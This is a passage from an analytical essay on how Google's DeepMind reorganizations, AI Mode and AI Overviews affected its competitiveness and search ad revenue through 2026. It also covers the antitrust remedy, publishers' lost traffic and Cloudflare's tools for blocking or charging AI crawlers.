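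The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from unnamed people speaking in the week of Gemini 3's release, when almost any earlier decision by Google was likely to look good. The timing also weakens the link, since Gemini 3 came out two years and seven months after the merger. In between, Google had reorganized at least twice more, and the Search team had cut back its own reviews of new products.

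Google's other advantages cannot by themselves explain why it caught up two years after Bard disappointed in 2023, because it already had them then. It designed its first AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), more than a decade ago. In 2023 it also had large profits, a great store of data from Search and YouTube, and many of the field's best researchers.

But they may have mattered more as the race became more expensive. Companies that relied on Nvidia's chips had to compete for a limited supply, while Google could train its models on its own chips. Google could also pay for much of its expansion out of cash flow, and was borrowing a smaller share of the cost than the other giant cloud companies, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Even so, Google told investors in the summer of 2026 that computing capacity was still constrained.

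Hassabis's remark about computing power suggests that these explanations cannot be fully separated. If Google did not have enough chips for two leading projects, the shortage was one reason to merge, and the merger helped partly by putting the available chips behind a single project.

The 2026 setback counts against any simple version of either argument. Google still had a unified lab, its own chips and plenty of money when it fell to tenth place, but rivals had pulled ahead in coding and several important researchers had left. Centralization may even have made the coding mistake more damaging, since a company with one main lab has no other team pursuing a different approach. Defenders of the merger can fairly answer that it was meant to let Google carry out decisions quickly, not to guarantee that they were good.

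Kavukcuoglu may well deserve credit for Argon and the recovery that autumn, but more because of work he did before August than because of his new title. Google had been shifting researchers and computing power toward coding since the start of the year. By April it had a coding "strike team", with co-founder Sergey Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved, according to reporting by The Information cited in Shao. Google had also said that Gemini 4 was in training before Hassabis announced his departure from daily management, in a memo that mentioned progress on the model.

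One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is badly underperforming, the company usually responds with a huge reorganization. If so, its reorganizations tend to come at low points, when some improvement would often follow even without them.

Of the three changes, the 2023 merger is the most likely to have helped, because it addressed a shortage that Hassabis could identify and the resulting model eventually led the field. There is little evidence of the separate effect of moving the chatbot team in 2024. The August 2026 change came too late to have shaped much of Argon, but it could have affected how quickly Carbon and Neon followed.

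## Whether chatbots threaten Google's search business

Google could build the best model in the world and still lose money on search, because people who get a good answer have less reason to click on an ad. Chatbots could hurt the business in three ways, and each would show up in different evidence:

- Users take their questions to rival chatbots. Google would then handle fewer searches, or at least fewer of the kind that advertisers pay for.
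- Users stay, but Google's own AI answers earn less than ordinary results. Searches would keep growing while ad clicks and revenue grew more slowly.
- Websites stop supplying the material that AI answers draw on. Publishers would close, block crawlers or put more behind paywalls, and Google's answers would eventually get worse.

Google publishes its search revenue every quarter but rarely says how many searches it handles, so outsiders can see whether the business is growing much more easily than why.

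### The cost of an AI answer

In early 2023, many analysts worried about the cost of chatbots. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search, though he expected the cost to fall quickly. His comments appeared in *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (Dastin and Nellis, 2023), which also gave two estimates of the added annual cost. Morgan Stanley thought Google's costs could rise by $6 billion if a chatbot answered half of all searches in 50 words each. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that adding such a system would cost $3 billion, a figure kept down by Google's use of its own chips.

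Both sums were large, but Google could afford them. Morgan Stanley counted 3.3 trillion searches a year, so spending $6 billion to answer half of them with AI would cost about 0.36 cents per answer. Google's search business brought in roughly $160 billion a year at the time, or nearly 5 cents per search. If an AI answer earned half as much as an ordinary results page, Google would lose more than 2 cents in revenue per answer, over six times the extra computing cost. These figures are averages, and many searches carry no ads, but they suggest that lost advertising was a bigger danger than the cost of computing.

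### Whether people are leaving for rival chatbots

The best-known evidence that people were leaving Google came from Apple. On May 7, 2025, Eddy Cue, Apple's services chief, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that searches in Safari, Apple's web browser, had fallen the previous month for the first time. He attributed the drop to people using AI and said Apple was looking at adding AI search services to the browser. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7 percent that day, erasing about $150 billion in market value.

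Google replied within hours that its total number of searches was still growing, including searches from Apple's devices. The two statements can both be true because iPhone owners can also search through Google's app or Chrome, so searches in Safari can fall while total searches from iPhones rise. Neither company published the numbers.

Cue also had an interest in the outcome. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be Safari's default search engine, and the court was considering a ban on such payments. Testimony that AI was already weakening Google supported the argument that a ban was unnecessary. His figures may still be right, but one month in one browser is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

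The judge, Amit Mehta, had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. When he chose the remedy on September 2, 2025, he wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been for decades, with the possible exception of Microsoft. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, and he let the company keep paying for default placement. But he banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google's shares rose about 9 percent the next day.

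Competition from chatbots had helped Google in court. The ruling suggests that AI companies could become serious competitors, but it is weaker evidence that they had already taken many of Google's users. It could help or hurt Google in the long term, since Google kept its most valuable source of traffic but its rivals gained access to data that might improve their products.

Google's revenue from Search and related advertising grew 19 percent from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, and Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, told investors that people were "coming back to Search more." Revenue can also grow because ads become more expensive or the economy does well, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown without ChatGPT. Still, Google would struggle to grow that fast if it were losing a large share of its commercial searches.

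### The redesign of Search

By then Google was offering two kinds of AI answer. AI Overviews are summaries above the links on an ordinary results page. AI Mode, which Google opened to all US users in May 2025, replaces the list of links with a conversation. In December 2025 Google began a test on phones that took people straight from an Overview into AI Mode, according to Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*

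The May 2026 redesign brought the two closer together. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) described them as "one seamless search experience" and reported that search revenue had grown 17 percent.

With the change, someone planning a holiday can read the summary, ask a follow-up question and never return to the results page. That makes Google a better substitute for ChatGPT, but it also moves the person from the results page, where Google had refined its ads for more than two decades, to one where it had only begun to place them.

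### The October 2026 results

Alphabet's third-quarter results, published on October 28, were the clearest sign yet that AI answers earned less than traditional search. Search revenue rose 12 percent to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Growth had slowed for the second quarter in a row, even though Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Abu-Fadel (2026) pointed out in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* that Pichai did not give the rate.

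On the call with investors, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, blamed the slowdown on "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode," according to a Register report reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). Monetization here roughly means revenue per query, though the quotation doesn't include "per query." The Register presented AI Mode as the cause of the slowdown, while *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) more cautiously called it one of several reasons.

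Alphabet's quarterly filing supports Schindler's account up to a point. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found that people clicked on 8 percent more ads than a year earlier and that the average price per click rose 4 percent. Together, these increases produce growth of about 12 percent, which matches the revenue figure. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks had grown 11 percent and prices 4 percent. The slowdown therefore came from weaker growth in clicks rather than in prices.

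If searches grew by more than 8 percent, the average search produced fewer ad clicks than before. Pichai's remark makes this likely, but it can't be confirmed without his figure. The click count also includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store.

#### An invented example

Suppose Google earns $1 from each of 100 searches, and 20 of them move to AI Mode, where it earns 50 cents each. These numbers are invented because Google has not said how much less it earns from AI Mode.

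Revenue = (80 × $1.00) + (20 × $0.50) = $90

The average search now earns 90 cents. If one search in five still happens in AI Mode, Google needs about 111 searches (100 ÷ 0.90) to get back to $100, or 11 percent more. If all the extra searches happen in AI Mode, it needs 20 more, because each earns only 50 cents.

Schindler told investors that most AI Mode searches are "incremental," meaning that people would not otherwise have made them. How much this helps Google depends on how much less an AI Mode search earns than a regular one. If a regular search earned $1 and an AI Mode search earned 50 cents, Google would lose 50 cents on each search that moved to AI Mode and gain 50 cents on each new one, so it would come out ahead as long as most were new. If an AI Mode search earned only 25 cents, Google would lose 75 cents on each search that moved and gain 25 cents on each new one. A bare majority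 of new searches would then leave it worse off, and it would need three for every one that moved to break even.

Each of his two statements also limits how far the other can be true. A search that nobody would otherwise have made can lower average revenue per search, but not total revenue. If AI Mode held back revenue, some of its searches must have replaced ordinary ones that would have earned more.

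#### How investors and advertisers reacted

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent on October 29, their worst day since it went public in 2004. Rijo put the loss in market value at $482 billion, more than four times what Alphabet lost on the day of Bard's telescope error. AI Mode was probably a large part of the reason, but investors also had other bad news. Earnings were $2.12 a share, against expectations of about $3.01, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Much of the drop in profit came from losses on investments in other companies, which have nothing to do with search. Alphabet also spent $51.4 billion in three months on servers, networking equipment and data centers, which is harder to justify if its most profitable business is slowing.

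Some advertisers were already moving their money. Marshall Evans, who places search ads for small businesses, told The New York Times that he was spending $500 a month for one client, down from $2,000 a month a year earlier. He had moved the money to Reddit and to streaming services such as Tubi (Landymore, 2026, *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*). This shows how an advertiser might respond to AI answers, but one client's budget is weak evidence about a business that was still growing by 12 percent.

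Landymore also treats it as a grim sign that search advertising fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, but its share fell because Google's cloud business grew faster. Cloud revenue doubled in a year, from about $15 billion a quarter to nearly $31 billion. Had it not grown at all, search would have made up about 57 percent of Alphabet's revenue, slightly more than the year before.

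### The innovator's dilemma

Roose had accused Google in 2023 of being caught in an innovator's dilemma. In Christensen's theory, an established company can fail by managing its business sensibly. It invests in the products its best customers already buy, and a new technology that earns less looks like a poor investment. A newcomer has no old business to protect, so it can adopt the technology sooner and lead the market by the time the technology is good enough for everyone.

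Google fitted this description when it held LaMDA back. By 2026 it no longer did, at least not in the same way, because it had put the less profitable product into its own search engine. The debate has therefore shifted from Google's delay to its earnings. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told the Times that Google was turning the best business in the world into one that "doesn't have the same advantages," and that its managers had underestimated how hard this would be.

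Google's defenders reply that AI brings more searches and new places for ads. According to Pichai, AI Mode searches are about three times as long as ordinary ones, and roughly one in five includes voice, images or documents. Someone who explains that they have wide feet and play on wet, hilly courses gives an advertiser much more to work with than someone who just types "golf shoes". Schindler similarly said that many AI Mode searches come early in a purchase, before the buyer has settled on a product.

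The new ads had already appeared by November 12, when Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, posted screenshots of an AI Mode conversation about golf shoes. Below the answer were four sponsored products from retailers, under a heading that read like part of the conversation. When Gabe clicked on one of the answer's sources, a panel opened with more sponsored stores. Rijo notes that these panel ads had first appeared in March, so they were not a reaction to the October results. Google was also extending AI Mode ads to ten more countries and introducing ads during longer conversations in the United States.

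None of this shows that AI Mode will earn as much as ordinary search. A results page can display several ads beside many links, and people expect to choose among them. In a conversation, people may want advice, and too many ads could make them doubt that it is impartial. But an ad that suits the conversation could be worth more per click. Google has not published enough to show how quickly AI Mode is closing the gap.

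However, the critics' comparison of AI Mode with ordinary search can mislead, because Google may not have been able to keep everyone on the old results page. In the invented example, Google's revenue fell from $100 to $90. But if those 20 searches would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT, Google would have earned only $80, and AI Mode saved it $10. Whether AI Mode was a mistake depends on how many people would have left without it, which nobody can observe directly. The rapid growth in searches is some evidence for Google's choice, since people seem to be using Search more because of the AI features.

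Google shows no sign of regretting the decision. In late October, one user posted a screenshot of Google's search bar without the AI Mode button, and several sites reported that Google was testing the button's removal. Barry Schwartz, who covers search engines, could not reproduce the change, and the same user still had AI Mode in other sessions.

### Whether websites will keep supplying the answers

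A chatbot can summarize a restaurant review only if somebody has eaten at the restaurant and written about it. Most publishers pay for that work with advertising or subscriptions, and both depend on people visiting their sites. If Google answers a reader's question itself, the publisher still pays for the review but earns less from it.

Several studies, like SISTRIX's study of the top search result, have found that websites get fewer visits when Google shows AI answers. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent without one. Part of the difference could be because Google may show summaries more often for questions that need only a short answer. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a later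 study of more than 1,000 users that also found fewer clicks to websites.

Google called Pew's method flawed. In August 2025 Liz Reid, who runs Search, wrote that the total number of clicks from Google to websites had been relatively stable over the past year, but she gave no figures. Pew and Google could both be partly right, because total clicks can hold steady if people search more often but click less each time. Even with a stable total, a recipe site could still lose traffic if its visitors moved to Reddit.

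Lost traffic gives publishers a reason to stop supplying material, but it doesn't show that they have stopped. If they did, the damage to Google would come later and be hard to measure, as fewer new reviews and less local reporting gradually made its answers less useful. Retailers are a partial exception. The source cards in Gabe's golf shoe conversation led to Google's own product database, and shops have good reason to keep their listings there up to date because they earn money when someone buys the shoes, even if nobody reads their website.

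#### Blocking crawlers or charging them

Site owners can respond by controlling which crawlers collect their pages. The oldest method is a robots.txt file, in which the owner lists the crawlers that should stay away. It works only if the crawler's operator obeys it. A stronger method is to block the crawler's request before the page is sent. Companies such as Cloudflare can do this because their networks sit between websites and their visitors.

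Cloudflare's AI Crawl Control shows owners which AI crawlers are visiting and lets them allow or block each one. In July 2025 Cloudflare also began testing a system for charging them:

1. The owner sets a price for each page that a crawler fetches.
2. A crawler asks for a page, and Cloudflare checks that it really belongs to the company it names.
3. If the crawler has not offered to pay, Cloudflare sends back the price and a standard web code, 402, that means "payment required."
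4. If the crawler's operator accepts the price, the crawler asks again. Cloudflare then delivers the page, bills the operator and passes the money to the owner.

An AI company can refuse to pay a single blog and use another site instead, so the blog has little bargaining power unless it offers something no other site can. If millions of sites used the same controls, AI companies would find it harder to go elsewhere.

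GoDaddy's decision to adopt AI Crawl Control mattered because the company registers web addresses and hosts sites, many of them for small businesses whose owners would never set up such a system themselves. Cloudflare's listing for an April 2026 Business Insider article gives no byline, but the article appears to be Barr's account of the subject. The listing does not show whether the article's author expected the tools to work, and it is not evidence of independent approval, because Cloudflare sells the product.

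These tools are least effective against Google. Publishers can use robots.txt to keep Google from training Gemini models on their pages without affecting their place in search results. But in 2025, AI Overviews and AI Mode used pages collected by Googlebot, the same crawler that serves ordinary search. Publishers could limit how much text Google displayed from their pages, but this also shortened their previews in ordinary results. Blocking Googlebot would have removed them from Google Search, and few publishers could do without the visitors it still sent.
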